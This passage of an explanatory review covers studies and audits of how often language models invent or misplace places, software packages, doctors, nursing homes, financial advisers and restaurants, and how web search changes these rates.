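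Their explanation is that a model may detect that it has no information about a very obscure town, and may have enough information about a famous city to detect that a name does not belong there. For places in between, it has enough to produce an answer but too little to reject a false name. The researchers did not test this directly, and they report averages over many models. If they are right, though, asking about a city like Port Ellery would be more likely to produce a false answer than asking about a village or New York.

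This is consistent with the evidence that models recall facts better the more often those facts appear in training text. A customer gets a false answer only if the model does not recall the fact and answers anyway, and an unfamiliar place name may itself make the model more likely to decline.

A second test gives some support to this. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions about places in six cities, using data from OpenStreetMap and Foursquare. All seven models tested in every city scored lower overall in Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, than in New York, and the researchers conclude that models hallucinate more in places with less coverage. But the overall score combines questions about whether a place exists with questions about its attributes and its neighbours. On the existence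 questions alone, all seven models did better in Sucre than in London, and six did better in Kabul than in London. The invented names differ from city to city and may be easier to spot in some of them, so this is weak evidence about any one city, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that obscurity alone causes the problem.

### Inventing a place and denying one

Wang and colleagues designed their questions to distinguish between endorsing an invented place and denying a real one, two errors that most tests don't separate. One question asks whether the Silver Spoon Cafe, the Haidian Library, or neither is in Beijing. Only the library is real, so a model that picks the café makes the first error, and a model that picks "neither" makes the second.

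The 20 models did badly. On the Beijing questions about existence, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 48%, and GPT-4o scored 41%, the same as random guessing. Denial was the more common error in most model families, but invention was more common in the Llama models, especially the smaller ones. Denial may be the more worrying error for a business owner, because an assistant that tends to reject unfamiliar names will also tell customers that a real café does not exist. But the multiple-choice format probably exaggerates both errors. Picking the Silver Spoon Cafe from three options is different from naming it unprompted, and "neither" is an easy choice for a model that is unsure.

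Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors through training. They trained models on statements about places, each labelled true or false, to favour the true ones. Standard versions of this method use one fixed setting to control how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. The researchers instead varied that setting according to whether the statement concerned a place's existence, its relation to other places or its attributes. They tested the result on a version of the questions that also offered "cannot determine". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on existence rose from 40.5% to 57.2%, compared with 43.3% for the best version with a fixed setting. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 29.7%. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 64%.

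Wang and colleagues report only total accuracy after the training, so it is unclear whether both errors fell. A model that had only learned to stop answering "neither" would also score higher, but it might endorse as many invented cafés as before.

### Software packages that do not exist

A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name. Public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, list the available packages, so researchers can check a recommended package far more easily than a recommended restaurant. This makes it practical to study open requests, in which the user describes a programming task and the model chooses which packages to name, on a very large scale.

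Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *PackMonitor* (2026), summarizing the study, puts the overall share at 19.7%. The models produced 205,474 different false names, and 81% of these names each came from only one model. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025) reports that 43% of the false names recurred across several queries.

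Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same set of about 40,000 questions to five newer models in April 2026. False names made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.8% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study, was also 3.6%. The leading commercial models had therefore hardly improved on the best of 2024, even though the questions had been public since January 2025 and may have been in their training text. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as its commercial rivals, which open-weight models had not done in the original study. Smaller open-weight models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the smaller of two Qwen models invented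 48% of the packages it named and the larger one 28%.

Even with a complete registry, false names are hard to count accurately. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared the models' answers with package lists from 2025 and reported rates between 4.6% and 6.1%. For the November 2026 version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries, and the rates fell by about a fifth. Some of the names previously counted as false belonged to packages that had appeared since the lists were made. Others were correct code, because a Python package can have one name for installing it and another for using it. Such errors are likely to be larger for clinics and restaurants than for software, where a machine can look up every name.

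In the newer study, all five models invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names, but by Churilov's counts account for about 42% of all false mentions. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models share training text in which people refer to packages informally, and that they extend the same naming habits too far. A customer who asks a second assistant to confirm the first one's answer may therefore get the same false name, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone can register an unclaimed package name, so a name invented by a model can later become that of a real and possibly malicious package.

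Researchers have also tested packages by supplying the false name themselves. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist. Of 17 models, 16 went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a worked example, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate of invention in the study, but it attributed a different false package to Microsoft, which would give a programmer one less reason to check. The paper chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so 16 out of 17 is not a typical rate. Still, in Churilov's study, where the prompts did not supply false names, only 4.8% of DeepSeek V3.2's package mentions were false.

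### Where customers get false names

Tests with invented names isolate the failure well, because a model that confidently describes Lantern & Quay cannot have guessed correctly or relied on an outdated register. But most customers ask for a type of business, such as a plumber, without naming one. Neither PhantomBench nor HalluLens measured whether the models that accept the most invented names also recommend the most invented names, so a false acceptance rate of 19% does not mean that 19% of a model's recommendations are false. The models tested are also old. HalluLens used models from 2024, and the strongest in PhantomBench was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which several generations of models have since overtaken.

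In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented names and on rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the rates for invented and rare names had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for invented and common names. If this holds for businesses, a model will treat a little-known clinic much as it treats an imaginary one, either describing both or declining to describe both.

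Customers can also get a false name from the assistant itself. Someone referred to the imaginary Dr. Whitlow will probably ask next where the practice is or when it opens. Both questions presume that the practice exists, and most models in PhantomBench accepted more false names when questions were worded that way. None of these studies tested such a follow-up, in which the model's earlier answer would be part of the conversation.

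An assistant with a search tool may do better. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before they answer, and that this often helps them decline, probably because a search for a made-up name finds nothing. They did not measure how often it helps. Searching would not help if somebody had already placed a false company in the search results.

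## Audits that check recommended doctors, care homes and advisers against official registers

Researchers need a list of real providers to check the names that a model supplies itself. US federal agencies publish several such lists. Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, lists the doctors, hospitals and nursing homes that take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, lists the investment advisers registered with it. In August 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki collected thousands of recommendations and compared them with these lists.

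### The same questions with search off and on

The researchers asked for primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest metropolitan areas of the United States, which ranged from about 600,000 people to 19.9 million in New York. They also asked for restaurants in 13 areas. In some questions they requested a list of well-regarded options, and in others they asked which provider the model would pick for a family member.

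GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range proprietary model, answered the same 2,010 questions with web search off and again with it on, so any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the search. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered from memory. It received more wordings of each question, and each wording three times, for a total of 10,854 prompts, so comparisons between the two models are less exact.

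Search raised the total cost of the proprietary model's answers from $20 to $163, because the model ran five to seven searches per answer and the provider charged for each one. A company that builds a cheap assistant on such a model has a reason to leave search off.

When asked for doctors without further instructions, the models often named a practice or hospital group, which cannot be checked against a register of individual clinicians. When the researchers demanded individual doctors rather than practices, the open-weight model's refusals rose from 22 to more than 60 out of 108 replies. Asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice did not increase refusals, so the researchers used that wording. The results for doctors apply only to requests in that format. Someone who asks more loosely may get the name of a practice, and the audit did not measure how many of those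 practices exist.

### How a name counts as a match

A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, extracted the recommended names from each answer. The researchers compared its output with hand labels for 150 answers, 30 for each kind of provider. About 98% of the names it extracted were correct, and it found about 98% of the names in the answers. Extraction errors are therefore far too rare to explain the results.

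A program then looked for each name in the register under the area's main city and state. An early version that did not check the state confused Miami in Florida with Miami in Oklahoma. If a name matched several entries, the researchers dropped it as ambiguous, which removed some very large firms, such as Morgan Stanley. They used a looser rule for hospitals, whose everyday names often differ from their registered ones. For example, "UCLA Medical Center" counted as a match for "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center".

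The table gives the percentage of recommended names that matched.

| Provider | Open-weight model, from memory | Proprietary model, search off | Proprietary model, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4 | 10.8 | 63.9 |
| Nursing homes | 0.06 | 32.7 | 71.2 |
| Hospitals | 25 to 44, depending on city size | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Advisory firms | 23 (gpt-oss-20b) | 44.1 | 51.8 |

The open-weight model named 9,081 nursing homes, and five of them matched an official register. Search made the proprietary model's doctors about six times as likely to match and its nursing homes about twice as likely, but it made little difference to hospitals and advisory firms. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that this is because rankings, directories and review sites cover hospitals and large firms thoroughly, while web coverage of most individual doctors and nursing homes is sparse and scattered. This is an interpretation,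 since they did not measure web coverage, but it fits the evidence that models recall an entity better when more documents mention it.

For hospitals and advisory firms, the match rate is a poor guide to how many names are false. The hospital figures depend heavily on how the program treats names, so they do not mean that the model invents half its hospitals. Under the stricter rule that applied to other providers, only 35.8% of hospitals matched even with search on. Small advisers in the United States generally register with a state instead of the SEC, so a real local firm can be missing from the list.

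### Matches by coincidence

Common names can match a register by chance, so the open-weight model's 4% match rate for doctors doesn't necessarily mean that it remembers a few real ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki used the doctors' specialties to test whether recommended names matched real clinicians only by chance. Every question asked for a primary care doctor, but only 13.5% of the clinicians in the national file practise primary care. If the matches came from recall of suitable doctors, far more than 13.5% of them should be in primary care. If they were luck, the share should be close to 13.5%, because chance matches would reflect the mix of specialties in the file.

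The share was 11.4% for the open-weight model, statistically indistinguishable from chance. It was 79.9% for the proprietary model without search and 97.9% with it. The open-weight model therefore recommended essentially no real doctors from memory, while the proprietary model recommended some.

Even some of the proprietary model's matches probably occurred by chance. If 97.9% of its genuine matches are in primary care, as they are with search, and 13.5% of its chance matches are, then about 79% of the matches are genuine, or 8.5% of all the doctors it recommended without search. This estimate is rough because the model may also reproduce a real specialist's name from its training data and wrongly recommend them for primary care.

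The researchers also searched the national file for the open-weight model's doctors without regard to city, and 80% of the names matched someone. When they randomly shuffled the first names and surnames, 69% still matched, so a name match alone is weak evidence that a recommended doctor exists.

### Names that match nothing

Without search, 89% of the doctors that the proprietary model recommended had no match in the right city. Ibrahim and Zaki inspected a sample of the unmatched names and found that 46% belonged to a clinician in another city and the other 54% were not in the national file. If the same split holds for all the unmatched names, about 41% of the doctors the model recommended shared a name with a clinician elsewhere, and about 48% had a name that was not in the file.

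The 41% are hard to classify because the model may have reproduced a real doctor's name with the wrong city, or made up a name that a real doctor happens to have. The shuffling experiment suggests that the second explanation could account for many of them. Either way, a patient who goes to the address is unlikely to find that doctor.

To include suburban providers, the researchers repeated the analysis using postal codes for each whole metropolitan area. Without search, the match rate rose from 10.8% to 12.9% for doctors and from 32.7% to 39.2% for nursing homes. With search, it rose from 63.9% to 67.8% for doctors and from 71.2% to 75.5% for nursing homes. The exclusion of suburban providers therefore accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

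Some of the unmatched nursing homes were brands of assisted living, a lighter form of care that the nursing-home register does not cover. A family might visit such a place and still find that it cannot provide the nursing their parent needs.

Even with search on, 36% of the doctors the proprietary model recommended still had no match, and 56% of those names, about a fifth of all the doctors it recommended, appeared nowhere in the national file. Many may be real people whom the web and the register list under different names, but the audit doesn't establish how many. Studies of searching assistants disagree, for reasons discussed in a later section.

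### Surgeons checked by hand

Earlier audits were smaller, but people looked up each recommended doctor, which makes it easier to tell an invented doctor from a real one listed in the wrong place. In April 2023, Parikh, Oca and colleagues asked three free chatbots (ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard) for surgeons in the 20 largest American cities who operate on the eyelids and the area around the eyes. They published the results in 2024 as *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*.

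The chatbots made 672 suggestions, and the researchers rejected 133 of them, including 38% of ChatGPT's, 16% of Bard's and 5% of Bing's. Of the rejected suggestions, 87 were in the wrong city, 34 did not exist, and most of the rest were retired, dead or not doctors. Invented surgeons accounted for about 5% of all suggestions and 7% of ChatGPT's.

Many of the real doctors were unsuitable. Only 64% of the individual doctors who passed the first check specialised in this kind of surgery, and the figure for those ChatGPT suggested was 36%. The suggestions included two paediatricians and an interventional cardiologist. Wording also mattered. When the researchers asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts", as a patient might, fewer than half of the recommended doctors were specialists.

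Some of the same researchers had carried out a similar test earlier that month. Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, asked the three chatbots for four good eye doctors in each of the same cities. Of the 240 people recommended, 14 did not exist, or about 6%. Another 107 were more than two and a half hours from the city. Others worked in a different field, including two dentists and a podiatrist. Counting every kind of error, 74% of ChatGPT's recommendations failed, 68% of Bing's and 98% of Bard's. (The paper's abstract gives 62.5% for Bard, but its table counts 78 failures out of 80.)

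The two studies got very different results for Bing. In the first, 36 of the 80 eye doctors it recommended were too far away. In the second, less than three weeks later, only one of 173 eyelid surgeons was in the wrong city. The specialty, the prompt wording and perhaps Bing itself had changed, and neither study can separate the effects of these changes, so a single small audit is weak evidence of a chatbot's reliability.

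More recent evidence from small cities is also limited. *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?* (Gazan, Emrich and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Trumbull, Connecticut, chosen because the researchers knew the local doctors. They described a painful back, an injured shoulder and a numb hand, and asked each chatbot which doctor to see. All 17 of ChatGPT's names were appropriate, compared with 9 of Gemini's 21. DeepSeek gave ten names, of which four were appropriate and five were invented. Contact details were often wrong even for real doctors. Only 6 of ChatGPT's 9 telephone numbers were correct, and only 2 of DeepSeek's 15. Most of the wrong numbers belonged to other local medical offices, so a patient who called one would reach someone who could correct the mistake.

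In the largest surgeon audit, Haupt and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for orthopaedic surgeons 40,500 times across four cities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, ChatGPT refused just over half the requests, and fewer than half of the recommendations that the researchers classified were valid surgeons. The valid surgeons were disproportionately male and White. An invalid recommendation is not necessarily an invented surgeon, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the 5% for eyelid surgeons.

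Invented people made up 5% to 10% of the recommendations in the three hand-checked audits, while about half of the proprietary model's doctors in the 2026 audit had names that were not in the national file. Several differences between the audits probably contribute to this gap. Eye surgeons are few and advertise heavily, while a large city has hundreds of primary care doctors, most of whom have little online presence. The 2023 audits covered only the 20 largest cities, and at least one of the chatbots could search. Someone checking names on the web can also recognise a doctor whose name differs slightly from the registered version.

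The low figures may also undercount inventions. When a chatbot makes up a surgeon with a common name, someone checking the name will often find a real doctor with that name elsewhere and record the error as a wrong city. The shuffled names show how easily this can happen.

### The chance that a list of three includes a real doctor

Most assistants give several names, so more than 10.8% of patients may get a useful answer even when the match rate is 10.8%. If an assistant recommends three doctors and each has an independent 10.8% chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.892³, or about 29%.

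The chance that at least one of the three doctors matches the register is 1 − 0.892³, or about 29%, without search and 1 − 0.361³, or about 95%, with it. The chance that all three match is about 0.1% without search and 26% with it. Even with search, a typical list therefore includes at least one doctor whom the register does not confirm in that city.

Matches within the same answer are unlikely to be independent. If a model has good information on one city's doctors and almost none on another's, its matches will cluster in the first city. This lowers the chance that a given list includes at least one match, so the 29% and 95% are probably a little high.

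The proprietary model named a doctor in 67% of its replies without search and 93% with it. If each of those replies contained three names, then out of 100 patients who asked without search, about 19 would get a list with at least one match, about 48 would get a list with no matches, and 33 would get no name. With search, the figures would be about 89, about 4 and 7. Patients who get a list with no matches are worse off than those who get no name, since a patient who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

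The open-weight model's refusals depended mostly on the wording. It never refused when the researchers asked it to "list a few well-regarded options", but it refused 64% to 84% of the time when they asked which doctor or nursing home it would trust most or pick for a family member. Models in PhantomBench were similarly sensitive to wording, but in this audit the difference had little to do with whether the model could answer correctly. With the wordings it never refused for any kind of provider, only 5% of the doctors it recommended matched an official register.

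### Smaller cities

A model's memory of something depends on how often it appears in text, so the model's recommendations should be better in large cities. Ibrahim and Zaki divided the 100 metropolitan areas into three groups by population. The table gives the match rates, in percent, for the largest and smallest groups.

| Condition and provider | Largest third | Smallest third |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, doctors | 7.7 | 3.1 |
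| Open-weight model, hospitals | 44.3 | 25.0 |
| Proprietary model without search, doctors | 16.3 | 9.5 |
| Proprietary model without search, hospitals | 52.5 | 42.6 |
| Proprietary model without search, advisory firms | 53.4 | 36.6 |
| Proprietary model with search, hospitals | 56.6 | 48.9 |

With search on, match rates for doctors, nursing homes and advisory firms were about the same in all three groups, and only hospitals showed a small decline. The researchers conclude that search removes most of the inequality, which they attribute to what models retain from training.

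The researchers asked about each city repeatedly, so a few cities with unusual results could affect a whole group. When they allowed for this, the proprietary model's gap for advisory firms remained clear, at 10 to 23 percentage points. Its gaps for doctors and hospitals became uncertain, and the hospital gap that remained with search could be due to chance.

The open-weight model's gap for doctors probably comes from the number of doctors in each city, not from the model's memory. Its matches were coincidences, and a made-up name is more likely to match a real one where there are more doctors.

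The smallest areas in this audit have about 600,000 people, so the results provide little evidence about small towns. The audit also does not test the suggestion in HalluLens that models are most likely to accept invented businesses in moderately well-known places.

### Which real providers the models recommend

Ibrahim and Zaki also compared the quality of the providers that matched. Medicare rates nursing homes from one to five stars, and the average home in these areas has 2.88. The matched nursing homes recommended by the proprietary model averaged 3.40 stars without search and 4.44 with it. Matched hospitals stayed close to the overall average of 3.37, with 3.43 stars without search and 3.50 with it.

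The results for advisory firms were more troubling. Firms must report criminal charges, regulatory sanctions and certain court findings to the SEC, and 5.1% of those on its register have reported at least one. Among the matched firms that the proprietary model recommended without search, the share was 18.3%. For the open-weight model, it was 39.4%. With search on, the share fell to 1.7%.

Much of the difference comes from firm size. Large firms have more employees who can get into trouble, and models without search mostly recommend large firms. Among firms with more than 100 employees, 22.6% of those on the register have a disclosure, compared with 31.5% of those the proprietary model recommended without search. That is 1.4 times the register's share, so the figure of 3.6 exaggerates how badly the model chooses between firms of similar size. The model also recommended some large firms repeatedly,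 and counting each firm once lowers the overall share with a disclosure from 18.3% to 9.0%.

Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that misconduct makes a firm easier for a model to recall, because enforcement actions generate news coverage. If so, a model without search will tend to recommend firms with more coverage, whether good or bad. With search, the model recommended more small local firms, and large firms fell from 55% of its matches to 13%. The audit counts all disclosures equally, although they vary widely in seriousness, so its figures do not show how many of these firms a customer should avoid.

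### Restaurants

No national register rates American restaurants, so the researchers looked for each recommended restaurant on Google Maps. They found 70% of the distinct restaurants the open-weight model named. For the proprietary model, they found 96% when it answered without search and 99.5%, or all but one of about 200, when it used search.

These percentages count each restaurant once, whereas the figures for doctors count every recommendation, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, without search, the same proprietary model almost always named a real restaurant but rarely named a doctor who could be confirmed in the register. Restaurants attract far more reviews and articles than family doctors do. The questions were about whole cities, though, and a model has much less choice when a request is about a single neighbourhood, which the next section covers.

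The restaurants that the models recommended stood out more for being well known than for being highly rated. The typical restaurant in the comparison sample, which the researchers drew from city inspection lists, had 357 Google reviews. The open-weight model's recommendations had 5.3 times as many, while the proprietary model's had 3.6 times as many without search and 2.9 times as many with it. The recommended restaurants' average ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher than the sample's. Google Maps' own suggestions had 4.8 times as many reviews as the typical restaurant, so the bias towards popular places is not specific to language models.

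### Telling users where a name came from

With search on, the model's cited sources varied greatly by type of provider. Government websites made up 36% of citations for nursing homes, 21% for advisory firms, 10% for hospitals and 0.3% for doctors. Most of the government pages cited for nursing homes came from Medicare's comparison site, and 88% of the answers cited at least one government page. For doctors, the model relied on hospital groups' marketing pages and appointment-booking sites.

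This may explain why search improved the quality of the recommended nursing homes more than that of other recommended health providers, since the model's searches led it to the official ratings. But the researchers point out that the source a system cites may not be the one that determined its recommendation. Some nursing-home citations led to commercial sites that repackage Medicare's data, and their owners have their own reasons to promote particular homes.

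Ibrahim and Zaki propose that assistants disclose the type of source behind each name. An assistant could tell the user that it had verified a nursing home against Medicare's comparison site, or that a name came only from its training data. They argue that this would be more useful than a confidence score, because models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They also argue that an assistant already has the information to do this, since it can sort the web addresses it cites into official and commercial ones.

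An assistant could warn a patient that a doctor's name came from a marketing page by sorting the web addresses its answer cites. To call a provider "verified", it would have to look up each name, because an answer can cite Medicare's site for one nursing home and include another that is not listed there. The audit did this with public files, so it is feasible, but the audit also shows that a simple lookup would often fail to confirm a real provider. If the assistant's lookup had as much difficulty with hospital names as the audit did, nearly half of the hospitals that the model found by searching would be left without a label.

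Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that, to be honest, an assistant that cannot search should refuse to recommend poorly covered providers, because more than 85% of its recommendations for them are fabricated. Their results support that figure for the open-weight model, but less well for the proprietary one. Without search, 89% of the doctors the proprietary model recommended had no match in official registers, but some of them were real, and a third of the nursing homes it recommended did match. A blanket refusal would withhold those homes, while labelling the recommendations unverified would leave families to check the whole list themselves.

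## Audits of restaurants and other local places

In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, a proprietary model named almost only real restaurants when asked about whole cities, but people usually want to eat near where they are. Chen and colleagues asked for restaurants one neighbourhood at a time, and on average 31.1% of the different names they received matched nothing in the area.

### Ten restaurants for each of 320 imaginary diners

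The audit covered 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities: 88 in Houston, 77 in Chicago, 71 in New York, 42 in San Francisco and 26 in Boston. The researchers created 320 diner profiles by combining five levels of household income, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of connection to the neighbourhood, from local resident to tourist. Each model answered 97,280 requests, one for each profile in each neighbourhood. For example, a model might have to recommend ten restaurants within 5 km of the centre of Back Bay, in Boston, to a woman in her thirties who lives there and whose household earns $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

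Five models answered from memory: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. The next section covers two variants of the experiment, one with a fixed list of real restaurants and one with web search.

The prompt required ten names and no other text. A model that could recall only six suitable restaurants could not stop at six, or warn that it was unsure of the rest, without breaking its instructions. The 31.1% rate therefore applies to models that must list ten names without caveats, a rule few chatbot users impose.

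### What counts as a match

The reference list merged two databases of places, from the data companies SafeGraph and Foursquare, as they stood in 2024. A program compared each name from a model with every food business within 5 km of the neighbourhood's centre. It used a text encoder, which converts a name into a list of numbers so that similar names get similar lists, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. A similarity of at least 0.9 counted as a match. (The matching rule also includes a distance formula, which alone would allow restaurants up to about 10 km away, but the reference list stops at 5 km.)

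A cut-off higher than 0.9 would reject more real restaurants whose everyday names differ from their database entries, such as "Luigi's" for "Luigi's Trattoria and Bar", while a lower one would accept more invented names that happen to resemble real ones. Both errors probably occur at any cut-off. Because the models gave names without addresses, an invented "Golden Dragon" counts as real if any restaurant within 5 km has that name.

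The rate also counts each different name once per neighbourhood, however often the model repeats it. Suppose a model fills all 3,200 lines for one neighbourhood with 50 different names, 35 real and 15 false. The rate is 30%. But if each real name appears 85 times and each false one 15 times, only 225 of the 3,200 recommendations, or 7%, are false. Real names may well come up more often, because a well-known restaurant suits many kinds of diner, and a diner's risk of getting a false recommendation would then be lower than 31.1%. False names could also come up more often, since models sometimes repeat the same invented names, as Churilov found with software packages.

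Restaurants open and close quickly, so a restaurant that opened in 2025 looks invented when checked against a list from 2024. To check this, Chen and colleagues also matched the names against Yelp listings from April 2026. The neighbourhoods' new rates of unmatched names correlated at 0.986 with the original ones, so the same neighbourhoods do worst with either list. But the correlation would be just as high if the newer listings had cut every rate by a fifth, so it does not show how many of the unmatched names are real. A restaurant that closed in 2025 would also still count as a match on the older list.

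### Newer models and busier neighbourhoods

The table gives the rates for the two pairs of models that Chen and colleagues used to compare generations. The last column is the share of real food businesses that the model never named for any diner.

| Model | Different names with no match (%) | Real businesses never named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3 | 91.1 |
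| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5 | 90.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B appears to have done worst, with about 41% of its names unmatched, a figure inferred from the average for all five models. The newer models improved by 8 to 11 percentage points, but nearly a quarter of their names still had no match. The true improvement may be larger, because a recently trained model is more likely to name restaurants that opened after the researchers obtained their database.

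Rates also varied within cities. In New York they were lowest in Manhattan and higher in several outer neighbourhoods, and in Houston they rose with distance from the centre. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each neighbourhood characteristic relates to the rate when the others are held constant. The strongest predictor was the number of visits to local food businesses, measured with mobile phone location data. An increase of one standard deviation in visits was associated with a rate about 10 percentage points lower. The equivalent reduction was about 5 points for the share of residents with a degree, 3 for the number of Yelp reviews and 1 for population density.

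The models invented fewer businesses in busy, much-reviewed areas, as the long-tail account predicts, since people write more about the restaurants there. But coincidence could explain part of the pattern, because busy areas tend to have more real names that an invented one could match. Coincidence probably also explained part of the pattern for the open-weight model's doctors in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit. Chen and colleagues did not control for the number of food businesses in this regression, although they did in their analysis of businesses that the models never named.

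Unexpectedly, the rate of unmatched names rose with neighbourhood income, by about 4 points per standard deviation. It also rose with the share of people who walk to work, by about 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent, walkable areas may have more small, private or specialised restaurants that residents know well but that leave little trace online. A model would then have less information about these areas, or the reference list would miss some of their restaurants. The income result compares neighbourhoods with the same share of graduates. Since graduates usually earn more, it does not mean that models invent more restaurants in rich areas overall.

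### Real restaurants that never come up

Models also leave out most real restaurants. On average, 94.2% of the food businesses within 5 km never appeared in a model's answers about a neighbourhood to any of the 320 diners.

Some of these omissions are unavoidable or harmless. The reference list includes cafés and fast-food counters, which a model could reasonably skip when asked for restaurants, as well as businesses that have since closed. Omission was also higher where there were more businesses to name. But the models could have named many more restaurants in 3,200 lines per neighbourhood, and they repeated a few instead. Better information does not fully solve the problem, since models given a list of 100 real restaurants still never chose 41.5% of them.

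Omission was less of a problem, though still severe, in an audit of assistants that could search. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) covered 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali, drawn mainly from Google's listings. Developer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity answered 96 questions from imagined customers, such as a couple planning a date or a remote worker who needs good wifi. In 2,208 answers over a week, they never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, the figure was 72.6%.

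Venues with their own website had nearly twice the odds of being recommended as those without, and venues with more reviews were also more likely to be recommended. A venue's average rating had no detectable link to whether it appeared, but among the venues in an answer, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. These are correlations, and a website may simply be a sign of a well-run business. Norly, which sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, funded and conducted the study, so it has an interest in showing that most venues don't appear in AI answers. But it published its analysis plan in advance and reported results that do not help its sales, including that a Foursquare listing had no measurable benefit.

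When assistants never mention a restaurant, its owner loses customers without any sign of it, though the omission may not matter to a diner who gets ten good suggestions.

### Yoga studios in Portland

VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* covers a wider range of requests, including opening hours, routes and table bookings. In February and March 2026, VOYGR tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on 345 prompts about more than 50 cities. Seven configurations, some with search and some without, produced 2,415 answers.

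VOYGR scored each answer out of 100. Up to 40 points depended on whether the places were real, open and located where the answer said. Another 30 were for meeting the user's requirements, 20 for completeness and 10 for whether a knowledgeable local would find the answer sensible. A place that is invented, permanently closed or in the wrong neighbourhood has what VOYGR calls a "fatal flaw". It scores zero and counts twice in the denominator. If an answer names four perfect cafés and one invented one, its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%, instead of the 80% an ordinary average would give.

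The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with search, scored 90.7. Without search, about one in five of the places that Claude recommended had a fatal flaw. When VOYGR asked it to rank the five best yoga studios in the Hawthorne District of Portland, Oregon, it listed five studios with class prices and instructors' specialities, but four of the studios did not exist.

Other answers named real places that did not fit the request. When VOYGR asked for cantinas in Condesa, a neighbourhood of Mexico City, some suggestions were in other parts of the city. Half of the suggestions for affordable rooftop bars in Seoul's Gangnam district were champagne lounges with $30 cocktails, and none of the answers included a warning that cheap rooftop bars are hard to find there.

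VOYGR discloses that it benefits from finding failures, because it sells a service that checks whether the businesses that models recommend exist and are open. It used a Gemini model as the judge, which checked each place against Google Search and Google Maps. Gemini was also one of the models tested, and VOYGR attributes Gemini's low rate of fatal flaws (1.6%) to its access to Google Maps. If Google Maps still lists a closed café as open, the tested model and the judge could both make the same mistake, and the error would go unnoticed. Because of technical problems, VOYGR ran some of its checks without search.

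The published rates are hard to reconcile. According to VOYGR, even OpenAI's model recommends a nonexistent, closed or misplaced business 8% of the time. Gemini with search has the same accuracy score, 92%, but a fatal-flaw rate of 1.6%, so the 8% and 1.6% figures probably measure different things. The benchmark is more useful for its examples, which anyone can check, than for its error rates.

### Closed restaurants recommended as open

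In another prompt, VOYGR asked for help booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had closed permanently. All seven configurations gave booking advice, including those that could search. The wording probably contributed, as it did in PhantomBench, because asking for help with a booking presumes that the restaurant is open.

Assistants can recommend closed restaurants even when users don't name them. In Bali, the assistants recommended 14 closed venues a total of 93 times, about 0.7% of the 12,439 venue mentions in their answers. Pitenin points out that reviews and blog posts make an assistant more likely to recommend a venue, and that they remain after it closes. A café that was popular for ten years and closed last month may therefore have a better chance of being recommended than the new one that replaced it.

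Pitenin concludes that closed venues are a bigger practical problem than invented ones, since only one name was likely invented, and it accounted for 10 mentions, or 0.08% of the total. But Pitenin used a strict standard for calling a name invented and could not verify about 1,340 other mentions, nearly 11% of the total. Many of these names appeared only once, and some were probably variants of real names. Invented venues could easily look the same, so 0.08% is a minimum. The evidence that assistants with search recommend closed venues is solid, but the comparison with invented venues depends on how many of the unverified names are invented.

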